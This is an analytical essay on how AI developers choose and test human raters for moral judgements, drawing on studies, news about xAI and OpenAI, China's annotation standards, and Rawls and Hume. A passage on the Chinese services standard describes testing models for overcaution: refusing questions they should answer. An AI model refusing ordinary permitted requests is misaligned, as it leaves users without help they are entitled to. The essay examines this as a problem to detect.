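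### Checks for carelessness and checks for dissent

While raters work, attention tests and repeated items check whether they are reading carefully. Neither requires the developer to be right about a moral question. Gold questions, which have preset answers, can penalise raters who disagree after careful thought as well as those who are careless, unless nearly every attentive person would give the preset answer.

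Some projects choose gold questions on which they expect raters to agree. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project in which people rated tweets for offensiveness in batches of 40 questions. Each batch included an attention test, two repeated tweets and two tweets on which the researchers expected no disagreement. The project discarded any batch with two or more failures on these five checks, which removed 12% of the data. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labelling with AI assistance, researchers took their checks for one set of texts from items on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier raters had agreed. A rater could still fail one of these items through honest disagreement, but two or three failures would be hard to explain that way. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI had already built its benchmark from items on which several trusted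 raters agreed.

Other projects use gold questions for subjective matters without limiting them to clear cases. *MultiProSE* (2025) collected judgements of the sentiment and emotion in Arabic texts. One of the researchers wrote the answer key, and each round of work contained 100 texts from it. The project told raters when they got one of these wrong, and discarded work that scored below 70%.

A similar cutoff in moral rating could remove the wrong person. Suppose 12 of 20 gold questions are clear and the other eight concern jokes about religion, all of which the developer considers harmful. A careful rater who finds the jokes harmless will score 60%. A careless rater who shares the developer's views but reads only two thirds of the questions, and guesses between two answers on the rest, will average about 83%. A 70% cutoff removes the careful rater and usually keeps the careless one. On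 the 12 clear questions alone, the careful rater would score 100% and the careless one would still average about 83%.

When the answers to gold questions are contested, telling raters about their mistakes makes matters worse, because careful raters soon learn which answers will let them keep their jobs. Rawls excluded verdicts from which the judge stands to gain, and a rater whose income depends on these questions gains by agreeing with the set answers.

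A gold check can also miss raters who object to too much. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), a dataset for testing whether AI models can recognise content that conflicts with people's values, included ten items that were very likely inappropriate in each set of 50. Work in a language counted as satisfactory if native speakers judged more than 95% of these items inappropriate. A rater who judged every item inappropriate would have scored 100%. The project had another safeguard, since two raters judged each item and a third settled disagreements, but adding clearly acceptable items to the check would have been simple.

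Developers can also look for poor raters without gold questions by comparing raters' answers with one another. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on data whose collectors had already identified spammers, meaning people whose work failed other quality checks. In one dataset, 19 of the 123 people who judged the safety of AI conversations were spammers. One method ranked raters by their average agreement (kappa) with other raters, and the other two used more elaborate statistics. The researchers then removed the raters with the lowest scores.

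The methods often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. On the safety data, two of the three methods did slightly better than removing nobody, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of raters. On the other dataset, a survey of crowdworkers' opinions, none did better than removing nobody. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that removing under 5% of raters works best. They also found that most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, which can produce fairly high agreement if that answer is the most common one.

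Checking for repeated answers is therefore safer than removing people for low agreement. *CEI* (2026), which asked people to identify emotions in short scenes, flagged anyone who chose the same emotion for more than 80% of them. It did not treat low kappa as evidence of bad work, and it sent scenes on which all three raters disagreed to an expert for review. *NUTMEG* (2025) found in simulations that standard statistical models of rater quality can underrate good raters who systematically disagree with the majority. Its alternative estimates separate answers for majority and minority groups, which would not help a rater who is the only one to notice a problem.

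### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer could check whether each rater is consistent, which doesn't require comparing raters with anyone else. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings do not express a stable preference. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers also examined three pairs of prompts in *PluriHarms* that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two harm scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person scored two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and 0.

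These examples are good evidence of unreliable rating, but the study's best-known result uses a different measure. The researchers had three language models sort the *PluriHarms* prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of the rater's scores in random sets of the same size

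A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives more similar scores to prompts within a theme than to prompts in general. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

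The size of this effect is uncertain. In a simulation described in an appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from consistent raters reversed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from inconsistent raters reversed 11. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts in *PluriHarms*, 17 reversals would be about 11%, and only the two counts together would come close to 18.6%.

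More seriously, the measure can penalise raters who correctly distinguish between prompts on the same theme. For example, two themes, privacy and weapons, might each have five prompts whose true levels of harm are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Rater E scores every prompt correctly. E's scores vary as much within each theme as overall, so E's ratio is slightly above 1. Rater F gives 20 to every privacy prompt and 80 to every weapons prompt, noticing no differences within a theme, so F's ratio is 0. A developer who filtered by this measure would remove E and keep F.

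Real themes may not contain such an even range of harm, and some raters with high ratios were no doubt careless. But *PluriHarms* deliberately includes prompts at many levels of harm, so a good rater should give different scores within a theme. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of raters can change verdicts about harm, but not that the remaining raters judged better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it in advance.

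Repeated items are a better check because a rater with fine perception has no reason to score the same item differently an hour later. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats to assess one person. They acknowledge that someone who consistently misunderstands what "harmful" means would still pass.

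Over longer periods, inconsistency may be a sign of learning. After the main phase of a study by Markiewicz and colleagues, raters kept on average only about 65% of the labels they had first given for each technique. The researchers point out that raters who always repeated their earlier answers could not improve. OpenAI was more cautious about change in its work on summaries, and included a standard type of comparison in most batches to watch for "labeler drift", a gradual shift in raters' criteria. The raters' preferences stayed roughly constant. If they had shifted, OpenAI would have had to ask the raters for their reasons to learn whether they had become careless or had started to notice something new.

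### Raters who use AI

These checks are much less informative if a rater gets the answers from an AI model. Some projects now try to prevent this. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* allowed its raters to use search engines but not language models. During the main phase of Community Alignment, Meta removed people it suspected of writing their responses with AI. It removed at least 350 people in all but does not report how many were removed for this reason.

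A language model could also help a candidate pass an unsupervised screening test. In Zhang and colleagues' study of summaries, GPT-4's scores followed the experts' scores far more closely than the screened workers' did, and current models are much more capable. A candidate who pastes the questions into such a model may match the answer key without forming a view on any of them. The test then measures the model's agreement with the developer rather than the candidate's. Asking for written reasons offers limited protection, because a model can write plausible reasons for either answer.

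If the rater keeps using AI at work, the developer pays for human judgement but gets a model's. A model that fails to detect condescension in a reply it writes may also miss it when rating that reply, and the developer needs a human judge to catch this sort of mistake.

Removing people on suspicion of using AI risks removing careful raters. A Brazilian rater might choose carefully between responses, write a reason in Portuguese and use AI to translate it into the English that Meta required. To an auditor, the result could look just like the work of someone who let the AI choose. A supervised test would show which of them can judge without AI, but not whether they let AI choose when unsupervised.

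## Specialist vendors, professional credentials and official certificates

Many developers leave the testing and supervision of raters to data vendors such as Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor, which recruit people to rate or write model outputs and sell the work to developers. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has hired many of its raters directly, while its rivals typically rely on large numbers of contractors from outside firms, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Many of the people who do this work are now professionals. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups pay white-collar workers to teach their jobs to AI models.

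A degree or a licence is easy to check and gives a developer some information about a person who has not yet rated anything. In moral rating, a credential is useful only if people who hold it judge better than people who don't. Researchers have tested this for professional philosophers, with mostly discouraging results.

### What a developer can see of a vendor's selection

Some developers find candidates through a vendor but run their own tests. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, so it had its own answer key and knew each candidate's score. When the vendor does all the selecting, the developer sees only the finished ratings and whatever the vendor reports about the raters. The developer can still add gold questions and measure how often the raters agree, but it learns nothing about the applicants the vendor rejected.

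The applicants a vendor rejects may include the people the developer most wanted. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 200 of them notice faint slights that the others miss. The vendor's answer key counts only obvious wrongs, so these 200 lose points whenever they flag a faint one. If 15% of them pass, along with 35% of the other applicants, the vendor admits 30 perceptive people and 280 others. The share of perceptive people falls from 20% of applicants to just under 10% of raters. However carefully the developer tests the 310 raters, it will find at most 30 perceptive people, and it may conclude that such people are rarer than they are.

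To check for this, the developer could pay a random sample of rejected applicants to judge the same items as the people who passed. OpenAI's unscreened group of InstructGPT raters allowed a similar comparison.

A vendor also has a commercial reason to prefer raters whose work its clients accept. A rater who often departs from a client's guidelines causes complaints and extra work, even when the rater has noticed something the client missed. But a vendor may see the same rater's work on many projects. If it kept raters' written reasons, it could tell a careful dissenter from a careless worker better than any single developer could.

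Vendors can also automate part of the selection. Mercor is known for using an AI system to interview applicants. Unlike a multiple-choice test, an AI interviewer can ask each person to explain an answer. But if a model also scores the interview, it will tend to favour applicants whose reasoning fits its existing standards. Developers would then train new models on the judgements of people an older model selected.

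### What a professional credential shows

A credential is good evidence of knowledge and normal intelligence, two of Rawls's four characteristics, but much weaker evidence of the other two, reasonableness and sympathetic knowledge of other people's interests.

xAI's recruitment in early 2026 shows how specific the knowledge can be. In March, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026), the company advertised for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts. They were to teach Grok about such matters as distressed investing, which usually means buying the debt of companies in financial trouble.

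Suppose a user asks Grok whether to buy such a company's debt, force it into bankruptcy and sell its factories. An experienced investor can tell whether the reply estimates the proceeds correctly, and a rater without that background probably can't. The investor may also know better than most people what happens to the workers and their pensions, but the credential doesn't show that the investor would rate a reply lower for leaving out these effects.

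Hiring by profession can also narrow the range of interests that a team knows first-hand. A team of 50 bankers knows more about finance than a team of 50 people from different occupations, but probably has fewer members who have been evicted or worked night shifts. A developer who followed Rawls would therefore sometimes prefer the mixed team, even for questions about finance.

### xAI's overnight tests

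In September 2025, xAI tested its "AI tutors", the people already training Grok, and dismissed about a third of them within a day. Business Insider broke the story, and the other published accounts rely on its reporting, so they are not independent confirmation.

On the night of Thursday 11 September, xAI told tutors to prepare for a reorganisation and complete a series of tests by the next morning, West Coast time. AINews' *Elon Musk's xAI Cuts 500 Data Annotation Jobs in Major Layoffs* says the results were supposed to decide their future positions. Diego Pasini, who had just taken over the team, organised the tests. Some covered science, coding, finance and medicine. Others covered safety, including red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Another test covered Grok's "personality and model behavior", and one was for "shitposters and doomscrollers".

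xAI emailed at least 500 people to say that it was reducing its team of generalist tutors, and offered to pay them until their contracts ended on 30 November, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports that the team shrank from about 1,500 to about 1,000. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* reports that when journalists asked for comment, xAI pointed to a public post in which it said it would increase its specialist team "10X".

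The tests needed different kinds of answer key. The medical test selected people who could supply evidence, because the right answer to a question about a dangerous dose does not depend on what xAI prefers, and a tutor could show that the company's key was wrong. A question about how Grok should behave may have no right answer except the one xAI prefers. If so, the test of "personality and model behavior" selected people to act as an extension of the company's views, in Coyne's sense.

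The experience named in the title of xAI's test, "Shitposters and doomscrollers", may be relevant, even though the title sounds like a joke. A shitposter publishes deliberately crude or absurd material, usually to amuse or annoy other people, and a doomscroller reads bad news online for hours. Someone who has spent years among such posts may recognise a coded insult that looks innocent to an outsider, or realise that an alarming phrase is only an old joke, which would be practice in Hume's sense. The same years might instead have made the person indifferent to cruelty, and the test's title doesn't show whether xAI tried to distinguish the two effects.

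The conditions were poor for testing judgement. Tutors took the test overnight, at short notice, while their jobs were at risk, so they had little time to review their answers and a strong reason to give the ones they thought xAI wanted. A tutor who was asleep, ill or caring for a child that night could have done badly for reasons unrelated to ability. It is also unclear how much the results mattered, since xAI had less than a day to use them and said the dismissals were meant to reduce the number of generalists.

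### From specialists to the company's own staff

xAI's plan to expand its specialist team lasted less than nine months in its original form. From the start of 2026, the company recruited accountants, scientists and even comedians, who were to improve Grok's sense of humour. On 3 June, Bloomberg reported that xAI had paused hiring for professionals in a range of specialised skills. The pause did not cover everyone who trains Grok, because a few days later Liang (2026), in *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China*, reported that the company was seeking Chinese-language tutors. It also kept its existing specialists. When an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink service replaced Pasini that month, the team still included hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

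In August, Elon Musk, who runs both xAI and the rocket company SpaceX, proposed SpaceX employees as another source of human judgement for xAI's Grok. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reports that he told them Grok would train on SpaceX's internal data, including their work, and called them the AI's "parents". According to a Russian-language news report, *SpaceX будет обучать ИИ Grok на данных сотрудников*, his reason was that Grok would inherit the opinions, ideas and beliefs of people he considers among the best on Earth.

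Under this plan, SpaceX employees would not be raters, because Grok would learn from their ordinary work rather than from verdicts on its outputs. But the plan relies on employment at SpaceX as evidence of good values. SpaceX presumably hires most of its staff for their skill in engineering and operations, so their jobs are weak evidence of good values. Rawls's objection to defining competence by group membership applies here.

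### Clinicians who judge replies to distressed users

Credentials in medicine and psychology are more plausible proxies for moral competence, at least when a user may be in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Over a few months, more than 170 of them helped change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. They variously wrote ideal replies, analysed the model's replies, rated how safe replies were or gave general advice. OpenAI identifies the clinicians by their professions and experience, and mentions no test of their judgement.

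Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and compared a new version of GPT-5 with earlier models. OpenAI also scored the new version automatically on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of the three subject areas.

| Subject | Replies experts reviewed | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o | Automated score: previous GPT-5 | Automated score: new GPT-5 |
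|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians and the automated tests both found improvement, but their figures are not directly comparable because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automated tests compared it with an earlier GPT-5. The automated score is the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's own definition of good behaviour, so a high score shows that the model learned the definition but does not show that the definition is right.

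Any two clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, about the same rate as OpenAI's InstructGPT raters. The tasks were very different, and OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its mental health evaluations, so the similar rates don't show that clinicians judge no better than other people. But the clinicians often disagreed despite sharing a profession. If one clinician's verdicts had been the answer key for a screening test with a 75% cutoff, some colleagues could have failed.

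The figures also don't show how much of the agreement was due to chance. If each clinician called half of the replies undesirable, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the reported range would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each called only a fifth of the replies undesirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair" and acknowledges that experts sometimes disagree about the best reply.

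Some of the disagreement may concern facts to which clinical training and experience are relevant, such as whether a message is a sign of mania. Training and experience also help with delicacy, since a psychiatrist may recognise the beginning of a delusion in a remark that most raters would read as a figure of speech. Someone who has treated many patients also has direct knowledge of what those patients want and fear, which is part of Rawls's fourth characteristic.

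Other disagreements are about what matters, and a clinical licence settles fewer of these. Suppose a widow tells ChatGPT that she talks to it every evening because her friends keep telling her to move on, and asks it not to send her back to them. A psychologist may be able to estimate whether the habit will prolong her grief. If it will, whether ChatGPT should still respect her request depends on how much weight her own choice deserves.

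OpenAI's emotional reliance category raises many questions like this. It covers signs that a user is attached exclusively to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. To apply it, someone must decide how much solitude is compatible with a good life and which obligations a person may neglect. Clinicians have relevant experience, and they learn about consent and confidentiality from their professional codes. But their duty is mainly to reduce risk to patients, and someone used to doing that might give too little weight to a user's wish to be left alone.

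The clinicians did not have the final say, either. OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe ideal and undesired replies. It reviews its definitions and policies with outside mental health and safety experts, then trains the model and measures how often it complies. Clinicians can persuade OpenAI to change the standard but cannot overrule the company, so their judgments serve more as evidence of what the standard should be than as what defines it.

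### Whether philosophers give steadier moral verdicts

Moral philosophers seem the obvious choice for the part of the work that clinical knowledge doesn't settle. They spend years comparing cases and looking for reasons on both sides, which resembles both Hume's practice and Rawls's reasonableness. Some philosophers argue that this training protects their moral intuitions from distortions that affect other people, a position known as the expertise defence.

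Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, tested this claim by checking whether philosophers' answers depended on something irrelevant, such as the order of the questions. They didn't need to decide which moral verdicts are correct, because if the same two cases lead to different conclusions depending on which comes first, at least some of the answers are unreliable.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with two other groups. Participants judged hypothetical cases related to three principles:

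- The doctrine of double effect holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means.
- The action–omission distinction treats doing harm as worse than allowing it.
- The principle of moral luck concerns whether results outside a person's control, such as whether a reckless driver happens to hit somebody, affect how much blame the person deserves.

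The order of the cases influenced all three groups by similar amounts. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

The second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), gave philosophers a better chance to avoid the effect. The researchers recruited hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy and compared them with academics who had graduate degrees in other fields (Schwitzgebel, 2014, *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*). If they had compared philosophers with the general public instead, any difference might have come from general education.

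Each participant judged two trolley problems. In the Switch case, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the usual companion case, someone stops the trolley by pushing a person in front of it. The researchers varied which case came first.

Participants also judged two cases modelled on the "Asian disease" problem, devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. A second version describes the same programmes by how many people will die, so under the first programme 400 people certainly die. The outcomes are identical in both versions, so people whose preference changes between them are responding to the wording.

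Order and wording both substantially affected philosophers, and no less than they affected the other academics. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case and different ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already knew the problems, had held a stable opinion about them beforehand or were experts on the issues.

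The results are consistent with many philosophers having settled moral views. Suppose that 70% of philosophers approve of an action when one case comes first and 50% approve when the other does. If the researchers assigned the orders at random, at least about 20% of the philosophers would have answered differently in the other order, but the remaining 80% might have given the same answer in either. Each person sees only one order, so the results don't identify the philosophers whose answers are stable. A developer who wanted to hire them would have to test each philosopher individually.

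### Replies to the experiments

Schwitzgebel (2015) thinks that two published critiques of research on order effects in philosophy make valuable points, but that both have clear replies. One natural objection to such research is that order effects can be reasonable. An earlier case may draw attention to a consideration that also matters in a later one, and a good judge should use what they have just learned.

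This objection can explain why a person judges the second case differently after seeing the first, but it explains the 2012 result about general principles less well. The philosophers were asked about those principles after they had all seen the same cases, in different orders. If learning from the cases were the whole explanation, the order should have made little difference to the principles they endorsed.

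Another objection is that a few famous puzzles are a poor sample of moral judgement. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) themselves describe the earlier findings against philosophers as limited. They point out that the expertise defence needs philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and less open to irrelevant influences. They tested for an actor–observer bias, in which people judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it or watching someone else do it. Philosophers' intuitions sometimes differed from other people's, but the results gave no reason to think they were more reliable.

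Later work is slightly more favourable to the experts. The study discussed in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* tested ethicists and laypeople for five biases. Ethicists showed some of the biases too, but had a small advantage in some cases. That advantage could justify preferring an ethicist to an otherwise identical candidate, but it is too small to justify hiring ethicists without testing them.

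These experiments measured quick verdicts on short cases, not the ability to build an argument or notice a consideration that others have missed. A developer might therefore get more from philosophers by asking them to write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring outputs, than by asking them to choose between outputs. But if the principles philosophers endorse depend on which examples they have just read, as the 2012 result suggests, two philosophers with the same training could write different rubrics because they read the examples in different orders. As a precaution, the developer could give several philosophers the examples in different orders and examine the criteria on which their rubrics differ.

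Randomising the order of outputs is also advisable for ordinary rating. A rater who has just read ten violent stories may find the eleventh mild, and a doctorate in ethics probably wouldn't prevent this. If each rater sees the outputs in a different order, these effects will partly cancel out in the combined ratings.

### China's certificates for annotators

The Chinese government is involved in rater credentials, along with employers and vendors. Its official documents use the term annotator for raters and for other people who label or write training data. Article 8 of the government's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires companies to write clear rules for manual labelling, check samples of the work and train the people who do it, to increase their awareness of legal compliance. The article does not mention an examination.

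Two national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 add one. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) sets out the following procedure:

1. The company that organises the annotation, or the client that wants the data, trains the annotators in the rules, the software, methods of checking quality and safety, and typical examples of risky content.
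2. It then examines them on relevant laws, their understanding of the annotation rules, their use of the software, their ability to identify safety risks, and data security.
3. Those who pass receive a qualification to begin work, and the company keeps records of the examination.
4. The company repeats the training and examination regularly and whenever the rules change significantly. It suspends or withdraws the qualification of anyone who fails.

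A companion standard on AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), likewise allows only people who pass an assessment to annotate.

The qualification differs from a medical licence because the state doesn't set the examination or issue the result. The standards also specify no pass mark or number of questions, so one company could comply with a searching examination and another with one that everybody passes. A catalogue entry classifies the annotation standard, *GB/T 45674-2025* (2025), as recommended, which the T in its number also indicates. Companies still have a reason to follow the standards, because the one on AI services is meant to support the official filing and registration of services that can influence public opinion. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published an English translation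 of the services standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are when Chinese companies compete so intensely.

The organising company writes the annotation rules, but the state supplies the main list of harms. Under the services standard, the rules for safety annotation should cover 31 types of risk. Many are wrongs that people in most countries would recognise, such as damaging someone's health, defaming them, invading their privacy or demeaning them because of their sex or age. But the list begins with violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. For services with special safety requirements, such as medical information, it also includes content that conflicts with "mainstream perception".

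An annotator can therefore fail at identifying risks for several unrelated reasons. One might not notice that a reply demeans older people. Another might notice that a reply makes China look bad but think that accurate criticism harms nobody. By Rawls's criteria, only the first has shown a possible weakness as a judge, and the second may have shown independence. A third might fail because they know too little physics, since the annotation standard's model examples of safety annotation include a question about how to build a perpetual motion machine.

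When annotators disagree, an official called an arbitrator makes the final decision. The company submits the result if the arbitrator approves it, and otherwise discards the item or has it annotated again. The standard requires the company to keep a record of the arbitration, which could help it find out whether a dissenting annotator had noticed something important. But the arbitrator has passed the same kind of examination on the same rules as the annotators, and the company doesn't have to consult the dissenter. The training data then contains a single answer and no record of the disagreement.

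The services standard calls for at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse to answer. To detect overcaution, it also calls for at least 500 that the model should not refuse, including questions on China's political system, religion, ethnicity and gender. A model that refuses everything will fail this second set. The annotation standard has no equivalent requirement for the annotators' examination, so an annotator who flags every mention of religion as a risk could pass if the company tested only for missed risks.

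The standard also recommends fewer safety annotations than an earlier draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). The draft said they should make up at least 30% of the annotated data used for fine-tuning. The final version recommends at least 3%, and at least 200 items for each type of risk, or 6,200 items for all 31 types. If a company divided these equally among 100 annotators, each would judge 62, or two of each type, which is very little practice at recognising any one type.

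Inspectors would also learn less about annotators' judgement under the final version. Under the draft, they were to select annotators at random, interview them about typical risks and question them about the rules. The final version replaces these interviews with a review of the training materials, the examination content and the records of who passed. An inspector can therefore confirm that every annotator holds a qualification without asking any of them to judge a reply.

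## Whether moral competence can be certified without assuming the answers

When a company tests raters on its own rules or compares their answers with its staff's, a high score is evidence of moral competence only to the extent that the company's answers are right. The company can't mark the test reliably unless it already knows the right answers, in which case it has little to learn from the raters.

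### The circularity argument

The difficulty amounts to a short argument:

1. A developer collects ratings to find out which outputs are harmful.
2. Only the ratings of competent raters are evidence of this.
3. The developer counts raters as competent if they agree with it about which outputs are harmful.
4. Therefore, the ratings can only tell the developer what it already believed.

The conclusion follows if competence requires agreement about every output. Any rating that differed from the developer's view would then show that the rater was incompetent, and the developer would discard it. The same point can be put in terms of probability. When a rater calls an output harmful, the developer should revise its odds that the output really is harmful as follows:

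new odds = old odds × P(rated harmful | harmful) / P(rated harmful | harmless)

If the developer thinks an output is harmful and keeps only raters who are certain to agree, those raters will call the output harmful whether or not it is. The probability of that verdict is 1 in either case, so it doesn't change the odds that the output is harmful.

The argument does not fully hold in practice, because a test covers only a sample of the developer's views. Raters who pass go on to judge many outputs that the staff have never considered, and can tell the developer something new about them. Suppose the developer thinks a new kind of output is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and three raters, each right 70% of the time, all call it harmful. If they make their mistakes independently, the probability that it is harmful rises to about 93%. But if the test has selected people with such similar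 outlooks that they always make the same mistakes, the probability rises only to 70%, as it would with one rater. Screening for agreement can therefore make ratings less informative even on subjects that the test left out.

A small change in a test's items can exclude every candidate who consistently disagrees with the key on a subject the test covers. Suppose a developer's staff wrongly think jokes about stammering are harmless, and its test has 20 items and a cutoff of 80%. If four items are jokes about stammering, a candidate who objects to all four can still pass by matching the key on the other 16. If five are, a candidate who objects to all five fails. The developer will then find that none of its raters consistently objects to such jokes, and may take this as confirmation that its staff were right.

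A good defence of answer keys, which the circularity argument leaves out, is that a developer could test raters on outputs whose harmfulness hardly anyone doubts, such as a message urging a teenager to commit suicide. The test would assume some answers, but only secure ones. A laboratory similarly checks a thermometer in melting ice, where it already knows the temperature, and then trusts it elsewhere. Passing such a test is necessary for a rater's competence but not sufficient, because a person who recognises an incitement to suicide may still miss condescension, whereas a thermometer accurate at 0°C is usually accurate at 20°C too.

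### Rawls's rule and written guidelines

To avoid this kind of circularity, Rawls refuses in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* to define competent judges by their verdicts or principles, "at least at the beginning of our inquiry". Once a principle has earned acceptance in other ways, someone might reasonably use it to assess a judge. A developer could say the same of its own criteria, but it would first have to show that they had earned acceptance from people it hadn't selected for agreeing with those criteria.

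Rawls's requirement that considered judgments be "intuitive" guards against the same circularity. It excludes judgments reached by systematically applying a principle, since these can't fairly test that principle. An intuitive judgment needn't be impulsive. It may follow a long inquiry into the facts, and may even apply a common-sense rule, such as that people should keep promises.

Raters who work from written guidelines often reach their verdicts by applying the rules they were given. In the final evaluations of InstructGPT, raters normally had to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness. The instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues reproduce, made an exception for an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task belonged to a high-stakes area such as medical advice. A rater who ranked a cautious reply first by following this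 rule gave OpenAI no evidence that caution should come first. But the instructions don't define "slightly", so raters had to decide for themselves whether a reply was only slightly less harmless, and their rankings could be informative about that judgment.

A developer could evaluate its guidelines with the four tests that Rawls proposes for principles. Competent judges who have never seen the guidelines should mostly reach the verdicts that the guidelines require. Competent judges should also come to accept the guidelines after open criticism. The guidelines should settle disputed and new cases in ways that nearly all of these judges find acceptable. Finally, where a guideline conflicts with some of their verdicts, the judges should feel on reflection that those verdicts were mistaken. Rawls gives the example of people who blame others for traits that those others could not have changed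 even if they had chosen to. People often withdraw such blame when someone points out that it is unfair. A developer couldn't run these tests with raters who expect to lose their jobs for criticising the guidelines.

Rawls's charge that ideologies define competence by group membership applies to answer keys as well as to guidelines. It fits a key written by a company's staff if the company's only defence of the key is that its own people wrote it. The key isn't ideological merely because staff wrote it, since they may have spent months reading outputs and arguing about them, which would make them better informed.

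Several philosophers think that Rawls's own method is still circular, on a larger scale. They mainly criticize his later book *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which also checks principles against considered judgments. Weissbord reports in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories* that R. M. Hare accused Rawls of finding people with whom he enjoys "a cosy unanimity" and concluding that they have reached the truth. Peter Singer asked why anyone should trust our considered judgments as fixed points, when they may be left over from discarded religions or warped attitudes to sex. Richard Brandt thought the method might only reshuffle prejudices. Norman Daniels replied that Rawls does not treat the judgments as fixed, since philosophical arguments and background theories can overturn them, although Weissbord doubts that this reply fully succeeds.

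Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, raises an objection that applies more directly to raters. Rawls excludes any judgment on which competent judges disagree, and Alican argues that the judgments left are mostly ones people already accept. A developer would have the same problem if it scored candidates only on items that every competent person answers alike. Its answer key would be hard to dispute, but it would not cover the cases on which the developer most needs advice.

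### The parallel charge against Hume

Hume has been charged with the same kind of circularity, defining good art and good critics by each other. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, traces the best-known discussion to the philosopher Peter Kivy, who tried to break the circle by considering Hume's five qualities of a good critic separately. Good sense and freedom from prejudice are not specific to art, so people can recognise them elsewhere. Kivy thought the same was true of delicacy, because someone who responds sensitively to events in life will probably respond sensitively to art. He thought only practice and comparison required somebody to have identified good works already.

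Windsor accepts Kivy's view of good sense and freedom from prejudice but not his view of delicacy. Hume recommends cultivating a delicate taste as a comfort to people whose passions are too easily stirred, which suggests that many of them don't have one yet. Similarly, a rater who is easily hurt, or who cries at films, may be no better than others at noticing when a reply slights somebody else.

Other commentators have tried to show that the circle is harmless. Jeffrey Wieand points out that it affects only how we identify good critics, who could exist even if nobody could identify them. But this doesn't help a developer who has to choose among applicants, and Windsor adds that it leaves us with no reason to believe in a standard at all. James Noxon thinks the circle describes history accurately, since connoisseurs preserve the finest works and earn their reputation by appreciating them.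 A company where experienced raters write the tests for new ones could have a similar history. Windsor replies to Noxon that such a history doesn't show that the connoisseurs' taste is better than other people's.

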